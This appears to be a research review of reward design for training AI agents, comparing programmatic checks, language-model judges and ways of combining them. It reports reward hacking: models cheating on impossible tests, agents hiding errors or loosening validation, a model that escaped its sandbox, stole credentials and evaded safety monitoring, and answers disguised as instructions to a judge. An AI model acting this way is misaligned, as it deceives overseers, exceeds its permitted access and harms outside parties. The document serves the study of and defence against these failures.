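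Newer models still cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a research institute that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, describes agents that write the expected answers into their programs or attack the tests themselves. Some figures come from system cards, which are developers' reports on new models and their tests. According to the online summary *Reward Hacking*, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, cheated at rates of 37.5% and 20.0% in two versions of a test of impossible coding problems. These were the lowest rates among the models compared. They aren't comparable to METR's figures, because an honest agent can't pass an impossible problem, so the test shows how a model behaves when only cheating can succeed.

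In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked. People outside AI companies don't know how often such incidents happen during training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to be able to search a developer's training data for similar incidents and count them.

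### What else a model learns from exploitable tasks

Exploiting a reward may cause harm beyond the tasks that the reward scores. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model of the same class as the company's Opus models, using large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be exploitable.

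The model learned to exploit these environments and then behaved much worse in other tests. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of the closed system it was supposed to work in, stole login credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it tried to evade safety monitoring in order to cheat. The original model, before this training, never made an unauthorised attack.

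In tests without a clear grader, the trained model appeared well behaved. The team found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. They conclude that it had no wider aim but would do almost anything for a high score on its current task. Ordinary behaviour tests could easily miss this willingness.

Qi and colleagues think it plausible that reward hacking in training contributed to recent security incidents. Their experiment supports this, but they deliberately chose exploitable environments, so it can't show how much exploitation occurs in normal training. Comparing the trained model with the starting model also can't separate the effect of learning to cheat from the effect of so much extra training. If they are right, developers have a stronger reason to fix flaws in any reward, whether it comes from a program or a judge.

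### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

Most judges have known flaws, and a developer would like to know before training which of them matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this from two measurements. One is how often the policy already produces a flawed kind of answer, and the other is how often the judge accepts it. GRPO can reinforce a flaw only when both happen. They call the product the flaw's exposure:

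exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

The policy gives 256 answers per step. A flaw that appears in 4% of answers and passes the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.04 × 0.6 = 6.1 passing answers per step. Another flaw that appears in 1% of answers and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. The policy should exploit the first flaw sooner, even though the second passes more often when it appears.

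The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on mathematics problems. A judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. A separate program also checked the answers. The study covered 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as random characters, a bare claim to be correct, and text disguised as an instruction to the judge.

The untrained policy gave such answers only 19 times in 174,760, too rarely for training to reinforce them. Lyu and colleagues therefore first trained the policy to imitate examples that included the flaws. Each flaw made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The team rotated these shares between runs so that the same flaw could be common in one run and rare in another, with the judge unchanged.

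The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. A flaw counted as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. For ten further runs, the researchers recorded a prediction before training. Four of these used a rule to reject one flaw, as a developer might do to patch a judge. The other six included only two flaws, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples.

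| Runs | Runs with exploitation | First flaw had the highest exposure | First flaw had the highest acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| One flaw rejected by a rule | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Only two flaws included | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Exposure was also a good predictor of whether any exploitation would occur. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a flaw with an exposure below 1.92. The team set this threshold using four of the judges and tested it on the other three, where its predictions were correct in eight of nine runs.

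A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge accepted two of the worthless answers far more often, but this hardly affected its accuracy on ordinary answers.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. Few other answers were accepted on these problems, so GRPO gave a flawed answer that the judges accepted about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy problems. This fits the earlier calculations for hard tasks.

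The main weakness of this kind of audit is that a developer must know which flaws to look for. It would have warned Froger and colleagues only if someone had thought to include code-like messages. The experiments also used one small policy that wrote single answers without tools, and the team had to plant the flaws. In the three runs without planted flaws, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps.

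The same reasoning should apply to a programmatic check, since GRPO uses both kinds of reward in the same way. A small model would almost never replace a scoring function by chance, so that flaw's exposure would be close to zero. A model that writes software as well as o3 might try it often enough for training to reinforce it. A developer would therefore have to measure exposure again for each new model, even if the check hadn't changed.

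### Finding the exploits

Impossibly good scores sometimes reveal that an agent has exploited a check. METR looked for unusually high scores on RE-Bench, then read every run on the tasks where it found cheating. HCAST scores can't go above 1, so a cheating run looks like any other success. For those tasks, METR had another model flag suspicious runs for people to read.

The monitoring model and the search for high scores both raised many false alarms, and both missed cases. On one set of RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model, both methods found the same two cases, the monitoring model found two more, and the search found one more. METR therefore thinks its counts may be far too low.

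Developers hope to see a judge's score rise, so they need a second measure to tell when something is wrong. OSWorld's rules revealed the problem with CUAJudge, and an answer key revealed the problem with the GSM8K judge. Open-ended work has no such measure, so someone has to read the results. A reader would have spotted the code-like messages in *Gaia2* at once, but the invented refusals that misled GPT-4.1 take more care to recognise.

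A model's written reasoning can help detect exploitation of either kind of reward. METR built a classifier to detect reward hacking from such reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past requests to o3. People reviewed the flagged cases and confirmed that the model had been reasoning about how to cheat. MIRI cites a benchmark by Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. But a post on OpenAI's alignment blog warns that written reasoning is a poor way to measure the problem, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

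### Whether repairs last

A developer can prevent much of the tampering with checks by moving the scoring code and the stored answers where the agent can't reach them. This blocks a class of exploits, including ones nobody has thought of. It doesn't fix gaps in what the check measures, such as the missing consent in the lamp shop.

A judge can't be isolated in the same way, because it has to read something the agent produced. A developer can show the judge less of the agent's own text, add a second test as Froger and colleagues did, or use a rule to reject outputs with a known flaw.

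Four runs in which Lyu and colleagues blocked one flaw by rule suggest that the last of these repairs may not hold for long. In two runs, they blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy exploited a different one instead, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. In the other two runs, they blocked the flaw that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same flaw as in the original run. These judges had 14 flaws, all planted by the team, so a judge with one serious flaw might need only one repair. The style check in *Gaia2* may have lasted because it covered a whole kind of message rather than one particular text.

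Fixing a check one flaw at a time has a similar weakness if the model has already learned to look for flaws. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained two open models on examples of coding exploits and then tested them on 13 new types. When prompted to look for exploits, both found about 35% of them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%, so a model that learns to find new exploits won't always use them unprompted.

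Developers could also leave the flaw in place and penalise the policy whenever a monitoring model catches it cheating. METR advises against relying on this. The monitor is itself a judge, so the policy can learn to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. METR cites experiments in which strong training pressure had this effect. It suggests using the monitor to find the flaw and then repairing the scoring code. If a model stopped cheating openly after training with such penalties, METR would want to look more closely before concluding that it had stopped altogether.

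## Designs that combine checks and judges

Programmatic checks miss failures they weren't written to detect, and an agent's claims about itself can mislead judges, so many developers use both. Hu and colleagues report a trend towards layered rewards for agents that operate graphical interfaces, because developers want the reliability of checks and the broader coverage of judges.

There are six common ways to combine checks and judges. In the table, C is the check's verdict (1 or 0) and J is the judge's score (from 0 to 1). The judge's invented scores for the eight lamp runs are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. They match the earlier examples except in run 7, where this judge scores the false promise of a refund as if it were true.

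| Design | Reward | Result in the lamp shop |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | C + 0.5 × J | Run 1 earns 1.5, run 2 earns 1.4 and run 7 earns 0.45 |
| Gate | C × J | Run 1 earns 1.0, run 2 earns 0.8 and the rest earn 0 |
| Ranking within a verdict | C, adjusted by up to 0.05 according to J | Run 1 earns 1.05, run 2 earns 0.95 and the failures earn between −0.05 and 0.05 |
| Judge for doubtful cases | C where the check is certain, J elsewhere | The judge decides only whether an unexpected reason for cancelling is acceptable, so run 7 earns 0 |
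| Split rubric | Weighted share of criteria met, each marked by code or by the judge | If code marks nine of the ten points, the judge can give run 7 at most 0.1 |
| Generated check | C, from code that a model wrote before training | Run 2 fails only if the model wrote a test for consent |

### How a weighted sum rewards failure

When the reward is a weighted sum of the check result and the judge's score, a run that fails the check still receives the judge's score times the judge's weight. GRPO reinforces that run whenever its reward exceeds the group's average. The next table shows run 7's advantage in the full group and in a group of only the six failed runs (3 to 8).

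| Reward | All eight runs | Six failures only |
|---|---|---|
| Check alone | −0.58 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | −0.14 | +1.66 |
| Gate | −0.57 | 0 |
| Ranking within a verdict | −0.44 | +1.66 |

When no attempt in a group passes the check, which is common on hard tasks, the weighted sum reinforces the false promise almost as strongly as the check alone reinforced a real success in the full group (+1.73).

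Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, describe this problem in a system that trains a model to write software tools. Each tool consists of a Python function and a description that tells other models how to call it. In an early version, the reward was

format score + share of test questions answered with the tool + 0.5 × judge's score

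If the description names a function that isn't in the code, nobody can call the tool. The format check gave such a tool 0, but the judge only halved its score. A broken tool that still got 0.4 from the judge would earn 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and GRPO would reinforce it in any group with an average reward below 0.2.

Training went wrong in this version. The share of tools that failed the format check fell from 34.9% to 2.6% over the first five steps, then jumped to 23.9% and then 28.6% in the next two. Most of the new failures at step 6 lacked a function name.

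The 0.2 may not have caused this. Tam and colleagues also write that training stopped broken tools before the judge scored them, in which case those tools never received the 0.2. Their other explanation fits better, which is that among working tools, the judge favoured code split into several helper functions, and the model took this style so far that the function named in the description disappeared. The arithmetic still holds for any system that adds a judge's score to failed runs, but this training run is weak evidence of how much harm that does.

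### What a gate removes, and what it loses

With a gate, a run that fails the check gets zero reward, regardless of the judge's score. Tam and colleagues recommend either this or using the judge only to rank runs that pass. They also changed their judge to give 0 when the named function is missing, and added this rule, with examples, to its instructions.

Their final system keeps the judge's score as a separate reward with its own weight. Removing the judge lowered accuracy on unfamiliar reasoning tasks from 78.3% to 67.8%, and on questions about large tables from 40.4% to 18.3%. It made no difference on questions about images. The team did not train on the judge alone. The version without the judge still used language models to try out each tool and compare answers, so its reward wasn't purely programmatic.

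With a gate, a high judge score cannot make up for a check that wrongly fails a good run. If the agent in the lamp shop records the other permitted reason for cancelling, the check fails the run and the reward is 0, even if the judge scores the run 1.0. The weighted sum would give it 0.5.

The AgentRewardBench measurements suggest how large this loss could be. If the benchmarks' rules and the GPT-4o judge made their mistakes independently, then out of 300 successful runs and 700 failed ones, requiring both to pass a run would accept 139 successes and 5 failures. Requiring only one would accept 278 successes and 135 failures. Real graders probably share some mistakes, so requiring both would accept more successes and more failures than this estimate. Even so, with rules like these, it would reject about half of the successful runs.

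A gate also provides no signal when every run fails, so it doesn't help with the tasks for which developers most want partial credit.

### A gate that blocks only damage

A developer can apply the gate only to damage and give partial credit for everything else. *Learning What to Change* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) does this for a tutoring agent that keeps a student's files, practice records and learner profile. In a typical failure, a student asks for an explanation of conditional probability, and the agent writes a good handout but then logs a learning event that updates the student's profile, although the student has done no work.

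Their reward is

(1 − V) × (0.35 × T + 0.35 × P + 0.30 × J)

V is 1 if the agent caused serious damage, such as changing a protected file or recording the same attempt twice, and 0 otherwise. T is the share of required changes that the agent made, and P is the share of rules about the order of work that it followed. Code determines all three from copies of the workspace saved after every tool call. The judge, which runs only if V is 0, scores the quality of the teaching from the saved files and records and has to cite its evidence.

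In the lamp shop, run 6 would get a reward of 0 because it cancelled the wrong order. Run 3 damaged nothing, so it would get 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.71, although the customer never got her money. The formula therefore still has the weakness of partial credit, which is that a run can get a high reward without completing the task.

After 250 GRPO updates, the success rate of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 60 new tutoring tasks rose from 51.5% to 80.7%. Success required both good teaching and correct records. The teaching passed in 93.9% of judged runs both before and after training, so nearly all the improvement was in the records, and a judge that scored only the teaching would have had little to correct.

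Wang and colleagues did not train versions with parts of the reward removed, so they did not compare the combination with the checks alone or the judge alone. They also tested with the same kinds of checks they used in training.

The results suggest that the agent learned restraint more easily than judgement. Successes rose from 13 to 30 out of 30 on explanation tasks, where it should leave the profile alone, but stayed at 12 out of 30 on diagnostic tasks, where it has to decide which changes are justified. On scheduling and on profile updates, successes fell from 6 to 4 out of 6, though these samples are very small.

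### Ranking runs with the same verdict

The most complete comparison comes from mathematics. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combined a rule that checks the final answer with a learned reward model. For an answer with reward-model score s, their method first calculates

position = (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

An answer's position runs from 0 at the lowest score to 1 at the highest, counting only answers that got the same verdict from the rule. A wrong answer then earns −α + 2α × position, and a correct one earns 1 − β + 2β × position. With α and β both at 0.05, wrong answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and correct ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a wrong answer always earns less than a correct one.

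The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 problems that the rule could check. The first column of results shows the average score on four tests with easily checked answers. The second shows the score on a test with answers in awkward formats, which GPT-4o compared with the correct ones.

| Training reward | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| None (after imitation only) | 48.2% | 50.8% |
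| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Rule alone | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Weighted sum, best of three weightings | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Ranking within each verdict | 60.8% | 69.4% |
| The same, with harder problems weighted more | 62.0% | 73.2% |

With the same two graders, the weighted sum barely improved on the rule alone, while ranking clearly improved on it. A reward model ten times as large made little difference, so how the scores were combined mattered more than the size of the grader. On a second, weaker model, ranking again had the highest averages, but it scored below the rule on this hard-to-check test when trained on easy-to-check problems.

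The gain in the last row is harder to explain. The extra weight multiplies all the rewards for a problem by the same number, which has no effect in plain GRPO because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Either the training left out that division, or something else caused the gain, possibly chance.

Most of the benefit came from ranking the wrong answers, which on its own gave 61.4% and 68.4%. A gate discards this ranking, but the policy can use it to learn from groups in which every answer fails.

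Ranking is also most dangerous in a group of failures, because GRPO rescales the narrow range from −0.05 to 0.05 so that it counts as much as any other difference. This is why run 7 gets the same +1.66 as under the weighted sum. On a task that the policy never completes, ranking therefore amounts to training on the learned grader alone. When Tao and colleagues trained on the reward model alone, using problems that were hard to check, its scores kept rising while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100.

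Whether to rank failed attempts depends on the kind of failure. In mathematics, the reward model could often recognise better reasoning among wrong answers. An agent that fails but writes a convincing final message can more easily mislead a judge into ranking the wrong run first.

*VeriGate* (2026) also uses the check to limit a learned grader, which scores each step of an answer. The step scores are meant for problems where the check gives every answer the same result. Training on the step scores alone performed significantly worse. *VeriGate* also tests adding the two scores on every problem, which requires the developer to choose another weight.

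### Sending only doubtful cases to the judge

A developer can use the check for clear cases and the judge for the rest. When Tam and colleagues train their model to use tools, code first compares the text of the model's answer with the correct answer. If they don't match, a language model decides whether they mean the same thing. The *Gaia2* verifier similarly uses code to check exact values and a language model to judge free text.

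Sending only failed runs to the judge can pass good runs that a gate would reject, and it needs fewer verdicts from the judge. But the developer has to decide which failures the judge should review. If every failed lamp run went to the judge, run 7 would have another chance to pass. If the judge received only failed runs in which the agent cancelled the right order and issued the right refund, it would see just the disputed cancellation reason, and the false promise could not help the agent. Tam and colleagues' comparisons don't isolate the effect of sending failed runs to the judge.

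### Dividing a rubric between code and a judge

When a rubric splits its criteria between checks and a language-model judge, the judge's errors can change the score by at most the weight of the criteria it marks. *OSWorld 2.0* scores agents this way, and a model marks criteria worth 11.5% of the total.

The developer also has to decide how to combine the marks. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) describes multiplying them, so that one failed criterion makes the whole reward 0. Run 2 would then get a reward of 0, because the agent never asked for consent. But as criteria are added, an agent will rarely meet them all. If it meets each of eight criteria 80% of the time, independently, it meets all eight only 17% of the time. The paper's design allows code to mark structured results and a judge to mark free text, but all fifteen tasks in the reported test used code alone, so the test didn't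 cover using the two together.

The evidence for rubrics comes mostly from rewards that use no code. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, compared rubrics with a judge's overall ratings rather than with a check. They found that rubrics improved the scores of smaller judges and made performance depend less on the judge's size. A developer who gives most criteria to code might therefore need only a small judge for the rest.

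### Adding step scores to a rule

*StainFlow* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) combines a rule-based check of the whole run with a model's scores for single steps. Its agents are trained on AndroidWorld, where a rule decides whether each phone task succeeded. ADMIRE's milestones serve a similar purpose, but StainFlow doesn't require the agent to follow one fixed sequence of stages.

A vision-language model first lists items that should become visible during the task, which in the lamp shop might be the order and the $60 refund. When an item appears on the screen, the item's value is set to the model's confidence that it is there. After the item disappears, its value shrinks at every step. With a decay factor of 0.8, the value of a refund seen with a confidence of 0.9 would fall to 0.72 after one step out of sight and to 0.58 after two. High values and sudden changes mark steps that may matter,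 and the model then checks each of these steps against related screenshots from the whole run. The step score combines the current values with a bonus for confirmed progress.

The advantage of each step is then

(R − mean of R) / std of R + η × (r − mean of r) / std of r

where R is the rule's verdict on the run, r is the step score and η sets the weight of the step scores. This is a weighted sum of advantages instead of rewards. If every run fails, the first part is zero and the step scores alone direct the training. An agent might then earn credit by keeping the right page open without doing anything there, although the bonus requires new progress.

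Hao and colleagues report a 3.2% relative gain in success rate after training, which would be 1.6 percentage points for an agent that succeeds half the time. Their comparisons include training on the rule's verdict alone and on three other step-scoring methods, among them ADMIRE and OS-Themis. Because the gain is small, the choice of step scores seems to matter much less than having a reliable rule for the outcome.

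### Judges that inspect the result

A judge can also gather the evidence that a check would use. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this for phone agents after each run. If the task was to take two photos, for example, GPT-4o writes a second task, finding the new photos, and the result it expects. Another agent carries out the second task on the same phone, then summarises its findings and the first agent's actions as two sets of short claims. GPT-4o compares the two sets to decide whether the original task succeeded.

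In the lamp shop, the second agent would open the order after run 7 and find it still pending, with no refund. The judges in OSReward had no way to do this.

ProRe's accuracy averaged 93.7% on more than 3,000 runs from three phone benchmarks. It improved accuracy by up to 5.3% over judges that only read the run, and by 4.0% in a small test on desktop tasks.

Inspecting a result is easier than producing it, but inspections can still fail. On AndroidWorld, one agent completed 66.7% of the inspection tasks and 53.6% of the original tasks. The inspections took 6.2 steps on average, compared with 14.7 for the original tasks, so they would add roughly 40% more steps to a training run.

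Dai and colleagues used the verdicts to help agents choose among repeated attempts, which raised success by up to 22.4%. The agents in this test weren't learning to fool the judge. A policy in training would be less able to gain from a false promise, but it could still learn to leave misleading evidence where the second agent looks.

### Writing the check before it is needed

In the last design, a model writes code once, and the code then does the scoring. InfiniteWeb and CUA-Gym do this when they generate tasks. Results from checks can also be used to calibrate judges. For example, Wan and colleagues fitted SeekJudge's calibrator to labels from OSWorld's rules.

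*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a system based on GPT-5 to choose a grader for each question. If the system finds no suitable grader in its library, it either writes a program, such as one that runs code against tests, or searches the internet for a small reward model and prepares it for use. It tests each new grader before adding it to the library. Programs can mostly grade mathematics and coding questions, but conversation needs a learned grader, so only part of the training avoids judges.

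The team trained two models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation, and averaged their scores across tests of all four. The Qwen figure for RLAR is calculated from the reported relative gain of 61.9%.

| Training reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Reward chosen by hand for each subject | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 as the judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
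| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.1 |

Training with RLAR beat training with the GPT-5 judge by one or two points on each model. RLAR had this lead even though GPT-5 also graded the conversation tests and part of the translation tests, which may have favoured the models trained with its rewards.

The comparison with hand-chosen rewards is less convincing. Those rewards used checks for mathematics and programming, a mixture for translation and a reward model for conversation. On school mathematics, the reward was exactly what the test measured, yet Llama's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 42.4%, while Qwen's rose from 32.0% to 95.3%. Llama's drop probably had a cause other than the quality of the reward. No version used checks alone, which would have left the conversation questions without a score.

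RLAR's savings are clearer than its gain in accuracy. Feng and colleagues report that it used about 80% fewer paid tokens than the GPT-5 judge and 75% fewer GPU hours. However, each of its tasks had a single written answer. To check an agent's work, the generated code would also have to find the right records in a changed environment.

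## What developers say they use

NVIDIA and Xiaomi have described in detail the rewards they used to train their 2026 models. Both use programmatic checks and language-model judges in the same training run and choose between them mainly by task. Other developers disclose less, but most of what they disclose fits this pattern.

### NVIDIA's graders

NVIDIA drew the 1.2 million runs for Nemotron 3 Super from 37 datasets in 21 environments. The environments cover mathematics, code, science, puzzles, safety, chat, long documents and several kinds of tool use. NVIDIA also calls them "verifiers", but it uses the word broadly, so 21 is not the number of programmatic checks.

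According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the model first trained in all the environments at once. A rubric written in advance set the reward for following complicated instructions, and a reward model trained on human preferences was used throughout. The model then trained on fixing real software problems, with a reward of 1 or 0 based on the project's tests. The last stage used only the preference model, to improve instruction following and general conversation quality.

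NVIDIA mixed the tasks because training in a single environment made the model much worse on other benchmarks. This suggests that developers can't rely on training on one kind of task to maintain other skills. But NVIDIA compared one environment with many, not checkable tasks with judged ones, so the result doesn't show whether skills carry over between those two types.

For long agent tasks, the April report describes a method that needs less compute. It takes recorded runs by expert models, picks the turns where the policy's next action is uncertain, and rewards actions similar to the expert's, so the reward doesn't measure whether the task succeeded. By October, NVIDIA had moved away from this method for its specialist agent model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that this model trains only on whole runs in working terminals, software projects and search tasks, with up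 to two hours per run.

NVIDIA also keeps most of the graders for Nemotron 3.5 Super separate. In a shared training stage, the system sends each run to the verifier or reward model for its environment. NVIDIA then trains separate "teacher" models.

| Teacher | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a judge of mathematics and science answers, tests for code |
| Video | Code that checks multiple-choice answers and the tracked positions of objects |
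| Visual tools | Correct outcome, with a penalty for repeated or malformed tool calls |
| Chat | A reward model that compares each answer with one from Gemma 4 31B and averages the marks on a rubric |

The reasoning teacher's tasks were 90% science, 5% mathematics and 5% programming, so a judge scored 95% of them, even though people usually call these subjects verifiable. The judge's job was to verify answers, which is much narrower than deciding whether an agent served a customer well.

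A final model then learns from the teachers. It writes a response, and the teacher for that subject gives the probability that it would have chosen each token. The token's advantage is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is log 2, or about +0.69. This stage uses no grader, so NVIDIA doesn't have to decide how many points of chat quality are worth one passed test. It still has to decide how much to train each skill. In the first round, 35% of the prompts went to the agent teacher, 25% to the reasoning teacher and 20% to the chat teacher.

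The video teacher's reward includes a small term for brevity. A correct answer keeps its full reward if its reasoning is no longer than 1,024 tokens, and 95% of it if the reasoning is 4,096 tokens or longer. NVIDIA calls this a preference of at most 5%. Plain GRPO could make the preference much stronger, because it would rescale those small gaps in a group of correct answers that differ only in length.

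### MiMo's mixture

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), published in October, gives the share of training tasks of each kind. Another 3% trained the model to follow its context.

| Tasks | Share | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, both agent tasks and competition problems | 68% | Tests, plus a judge of quality for the agent tasks |
| Visual design | 13% | Rubrics and comparisons for open-ended work, mostly pixel similarity for copying a given design |
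| General tool use | 12% | A rubric that code and a judge share |
| Cybersecurity | 4% | Code that compares crash reports |

In Xiaomi's security tasks, the agent has to write an input that triggers one particular bug in software that may crash in dozens of other ways. The team rejected a language-model judge as the reward because it gave different verdicts on the same input from one run to the next. They also rejected an existing programmatic check that accepts an input if it crashes the faulty version of a program but not the repaired one. That check goes wrong when the repair is incomplete or when the two versions differ in other ways. The team's own check compares the type of fault and the location of the crash with the original bug report.

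When MiMo-V2.6 is trained on professional tasks, code checks facts such as database values and file formats, and an earlier version of the model judges open-ended content. Before training, the team looks for criteria on which judges disagree, has another agent review sample runs, and builds plausible but incorrect solutions to test whether the rubric accepts them.

Xiaomi's use of judges on coding tasks is more unusual, because those tasks already have tests. On some tasks that the policy usually passes, the reward is

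test result × solution score × behaviour score

This is a gate, so a failed run still earns 0. A passing run with scores of 0.8 and 0.9 earns 0.72. The judge can enter the run's environment and inspect the code and its results, which the judges in OSReward could not do.

On most other coding tasks, a judge compares all the runs in a group and moves credit among those that passed. MiMo's advantage is the reward minus the group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation, so in the lamp example the two passes would start at +0.75 and the six failures at −0.25. Suppose the judge gives run 1 a quality factor of 1 and run 2, where the agent skipped the customer's consent, a factor of 0.5. Their advantages become +0.75 and +0.375, which add up to 1.125 instead of 1.5. Multiplying both by 1.5 / 1.125 restores the total and gives +1.00 and +0.50. Run 7 failed, so it stays at −0.25 even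 if the judge finds its false promise convincing.

The team restores the total because cutting only the positive advantages would leave the negative ones dominant, which can make the policy's output too random. They cap the multiplier, so the total isn't always fully restored. They then recentre the group.

Xiaomi tested the method by training a smaller model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, on code with and without the judge. Without the judge, runs quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate on a benchmark of long software tasks became hard to improve. With the judge, the pass rate kept rising through step 52 and the number of turns stayed roughly level. Separate audits found that agents trained without the judge increasingly hid errors and loosened validation to get past the tests.

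Both versions used tests to decide which runs had succeeded. The result therefore supports adding a judge to a good check, but it provides little evidence on whether a judge could replace the check.

The same judge sets a run's reward to 0 if it confirms that the agent copied a published or leaked fix. Such cases stayed below 2% of runs, though Xiaomi's figure can only include confirmed cheating. METR advises against such penalties, but Xiaomi also repaired the environments, for example by cutting off network access and deleting later versions of the code.

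### Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and UI-TARS-2

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an agent that splits a large job into parts and gives them to sub-agents working at the same time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, gives the reward for the model that coordinates them:

reward = task outcome + λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × finished sub-agents

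The second term rewards saving time compared with doing the parts in sequence. The third rewards getting every sub-agent to finish, which discourages the model from starting sub-agents that serve no purpose. Moonshot reduces both λs to zero during training, so that only the task outcome counts by the end. This is another way to address the problem with partial credit, because the agent eventually stops receiving it. According to the survey, Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the method.

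The formula doesn't show what decides the task outcome. Before Moonshot added rewards for parallel work, it had already trained its main 2025 model with both verifiable rewards and the model's own judgments of its outputs against rubrics.

*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes three graders for general training: rules, reward models that score an outcome, and language models that write out a judgement. Z.ai combines them because rules are precise and easy to interpret but only cover what a rule can express. It also uses human experts' answers as examples of style, because training only on model-written answers tends to produce wordy, formulaic prose. Damani and colleagues used programmers' fixes in a similar way.

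DeepSeek's practice seems to have changed the most. It kept learned graders out of reasoning tasks for R1, but Agnihotri and Kapoor report that it used a rubric-guided judge for V4. This isn't necessarily a reversal, because R1 already used a learned grader for general questions.

ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2, an agent that operates screens, partly by having the model score its own runs on general web tasks, a heavier reliance on a judge than most developers choose. This needs no separate grader, but the policy and its judge are likely to miss the same errors. *AgentOmnia* (2026) uses the more common combination of rules and rubrics, and its developers calibrate the judge specifically for reinforcement learning.

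### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini says the models learned through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning in a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading the chain of thought during this training, because it uses that text to detect misbehaviour and fears that grading it would make it less honest. More about the graders became public after OpenAI found that it had mistakenly shown them the chain of thought in some of the training of recent models.

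Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes these graders as language models that read transcripts and produce scores that feed into the reward. So OpenAI uses judged rewards for some of its training, but the incident doesn't show how much of it or on which tasks. Redwood, an AI safety research non-profit, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, including its evidence that the reasoning had remained useful for monitoring.

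Under this policy, the judge doesn't see the agent's chain of thought. The agent's private reasoning therefore can't persuade the judge, but the judge also can't use a plan to cheat in that reasoning as evidence against the run.

The 80 exploitable environments in the experiment by Qi and colleagues give a partial view of what Anthropic uses. Flawed rewards had evidently got into the company's collection, but the number doesn't show what share of all its environments these 80 make up, or how the company divides its training between checks and judges.

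### The choice depends on the output

Across these accounts, the form of the agent's output predicts the reward fairly well.

| Output | Usual source of the reward | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | Tests, sometimes with a judge to rank the passes | *Nemotron 3 Super*, *MiMo-V2.6* |
| A short answer in mathematics or science | Comparison with a known answer, often with a model's help | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |
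| Documents and changed records | Code for facts and formats, a judge for content | *MiMo-V2.6* |
| Original visual design | Rubrics and comparisons by a judge | *MiMo-V2.6* |
| Conversation | A reward model or a judge with rubrics | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, *GLM-5* |

Xiaomi's January report, *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), also fits the table. Xiaomi used code and a judge together to compare single answers with known solutions, and a judge with rubrics to score helpfulness and safety. By October, it was also using judges on code that had already passed its tests. But the January passage is about tasks without tools, so it can't show how Xiaomi's training of coding agents changed between January and October.

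NVIDIA's earlier models had separate training stages for different tasks. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) announced in December 2025 that the new models would train on all of them at once. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) then put office work, chat and safety in the same stage as coding and mathematics, and called that stage "reinforcement learning with verifiable reward". A developer's claim to use verifiable rewards therefore doesn't show whether a model did the scoring.

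### Why a strong model is weak evidence for its reward

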